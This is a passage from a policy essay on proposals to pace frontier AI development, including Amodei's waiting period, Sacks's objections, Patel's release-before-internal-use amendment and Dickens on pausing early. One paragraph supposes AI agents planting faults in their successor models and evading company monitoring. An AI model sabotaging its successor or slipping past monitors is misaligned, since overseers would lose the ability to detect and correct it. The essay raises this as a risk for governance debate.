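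The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. Suppose the old model doubles a laboratory's unaided research speed and the new one would triple it. In 60 days with the old model, the laboratory does as much research as it would have done in 40 days with the new one, so it loses 20 days of progress. The loss recurs with each generation, but it stays well below the full length of the waits unless the new model is far better than the old one.

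Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not provide that time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would total 84 days, even if each were a complete stop.

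These criticisms apply only to the waiting period. The fifth part of Amodei's plan could stop a company for much longer if its safety work fell behind, and lawmakers could lengthen the wait. But a longer delay would give laboratories and their investors more reason to fight it.

### David Sacks's objection

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that leading firms shape rules to protect themselves from competition. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of tests and audits, especially if they sell a single family of models. A company that makes many small, customised models for businesses would have to pay them repeatedly.

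Parekh reports that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a firm adapting a small model for an insurer would be exempt. Sacks's complaint would be a serious objection if the rules covered every developer. VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply to Sacks, that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove their safeguards. If lawmakers extended the rules to small models for that reason, they would strengthen his complaint.

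The waiting period seems less likely than the other parts to protect the leaders. If Congress copied Anthropic's version, only a model that advanced the frontier would trigger a wait. The leading company would have to hold back its best research tool while a competitor catching up could keep using its own. Testing and audits are more of a burden for newcomers, but a start-up that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an auditor.

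Sacks also thinks the companies can slow down without new laws. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told them they could avoid superintelligence simply by agreeing among themselves not to create it. He rejected both an approval system and an exemption from antitrust law, and argued that market pressure and liability for harmful products already discipline developers. Liability gives a company a reason to make its own product safe, but it does much less to protect the company from losing its lead while it does so. Competitors who agreed to limit what they build, as Sacks suggested, might also break antitrust law without the exemption he rejected.

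Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives a better reason for suspicion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was winning the race, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. Whether or not Amodei is sincere, this is an argument for letting legislators and independent experts set the details.

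### Patel's amendment, public release before internal use

Amodei's waiting period would let a laboratory keep its best model secret and use it to build a better one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, supports the waiting period but would start it later to prevent this. Under his amendment, no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

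The amendment would matter most when a company was slow to release a model. Suppose Amodei's wait is also 90 days, starting when training ends:

| Time from the end of training to public release | First research use under Amodei's rule | First research use under Patel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| 60 days | Day 90 | Day 150 |
| One year | Day 90 | Day 455 |
| Never released | Day 90 | Never |

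Customers gain nothing from the wait under Amodei's rule, whereas Patel's gives them the newest model first and makes the laboratory wait 90 days before using it to build a successor. People who want access therefore have a reason to support Patel's rule, as do businesses that fear a laboratory might keep its best tools for itself. The laboratory would also want to release the model soon, because the 90 days start only at release.

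Patel thinks the rule would also help developers find and fix faults, alert governments to what AI can do, and prevent one company from gaining too much power. Without it, he expects the gap between secret and public models to grow. Releasing a model takes effort away from building the next one, because the company has to build safeguards, deal with lawyers and train the model for everyday tasks such as making slides. A leading company may decide that it will earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current model.

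This reverses the usual worry about adoption pressure. Customers might want a powerful model, but a company that no longer needed their money could ignore them and keep improving it in private. Patel adds that as AI replaced more workers, each release might become so unpopular that companies would prefer to avoid the attention. Delaying a release in secret would then not be a safety measure.

The amendment is riskier when a model is unsafe to release. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are already unsafe to release. Each day a company spent on safeguards would delay the model's successor by a day, which would give managers a new reason to call the safeguards good enough. A rule written to slow AI research could therefore lead a company to release a dangerous model sooner.

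Patel would let companies take time to build safeguards before releasing a model, and would accept a more restricted public version. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research once Fable had been available to the public for long enough. The public version might refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it for that purpose during the wait.

He also argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is too dangerous to use for building its successor. He compares a company that does so to someone who thinks their pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. He reasons that if the company's monitoring can't catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, it can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents planting faults in the next model.

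That argument is convincing for a model that may pursue goals of its own, but weaker for one that faithfully does what it is told. An obedient model could be safe with a few hundred vetted researchers and dangerous with a hundred million strangers, some of whom want to hurt people and have unlimited time to look for a jailbreak. Patel claims that a company must solve all the problems of public release before it automates its research, but it does not obviously need to solve resistance to malicious customers by then.

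Companies could also comply in name only, by releasing a heavily restricted version or charging a price that hardly anybody would pay, so a law would have to define what counts as public deployment. Amodei's proposal for outside testing could reduce the other danger if independent testers, rather than the company, decided when a model was safe to release. A model that never passed could never be used to help build a successor, so the amendment would work as a partial pause for that model.

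### Whether pausing gets harder or easier

The proposals by Amodei and Patel assume that governments can still impose limits once AI is doing much of the research. Michael Dickens, in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, warns against counting on that. He addresses people who want to wait for AI that does most jobs as well as skilled humans, because it could then help with safety research. By that point, he argues, the profits from continuing would be enormous. He adds three more reasons to pause sooner:

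- AI that speeds up safety research would probably speed up capability research even more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.
- If a small group could do what once took a team of specialists, secret research would be harder to detect.
- A developer would be choosing between an uncertain catastrophe and the certain loss of its profits, and would be tempted to convince itself that the risk was small.

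He also doubts that anyone can plan for a pause in a society that AI has already transformed.

Some of this pressure was visible by late 2026. Anthropic went public in November, so its managers were answering to shareholders when they postponed training. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay, but it shows that a short one need not alarm them.

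Dickens concedes that the public already dislikes AI, and that if it starts taking people's jobs, their anger may create enough political will for a pause to outweigh the financial incentives against one. The Tony Blair Institute's commentary reports that 70 percent of Americans fear job losses from AI. Patel thinks AI is still a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs completely, so most of the political effect may still be to come.

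Job losses would not necessarily produce support for a pause, however. A pause on training would leave existing models in use, so an accountant who lost a job to one of them would not get it back. The accountant might prefer a tax on automation, a limit on layoffs or larger unemployment payments. People who expect to lose their jobs to a future model have a better reason to want a pause.

Fear of losing a job can also increase demand for AI. An accountant who sees colleagues being replaced may buy the best available model to stay useful, and also vote for a candidate who promises to slow AI down. The vote could matter more than the purchase, because a government can require every company to slow down at once.

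Dickens's argument is therefore strongest for voluntary pauses, in which each developer gives up more as AI becomes more valuable, while his counterpoint is strongest for laws. His advice to act early is supported by the difference in timing, since companies face pressure to make profits every quarter, while voters may wait two years for an election and then longer for a law. If his description of secret research is right, a late law might also be much harder to enforce, however many people support it.
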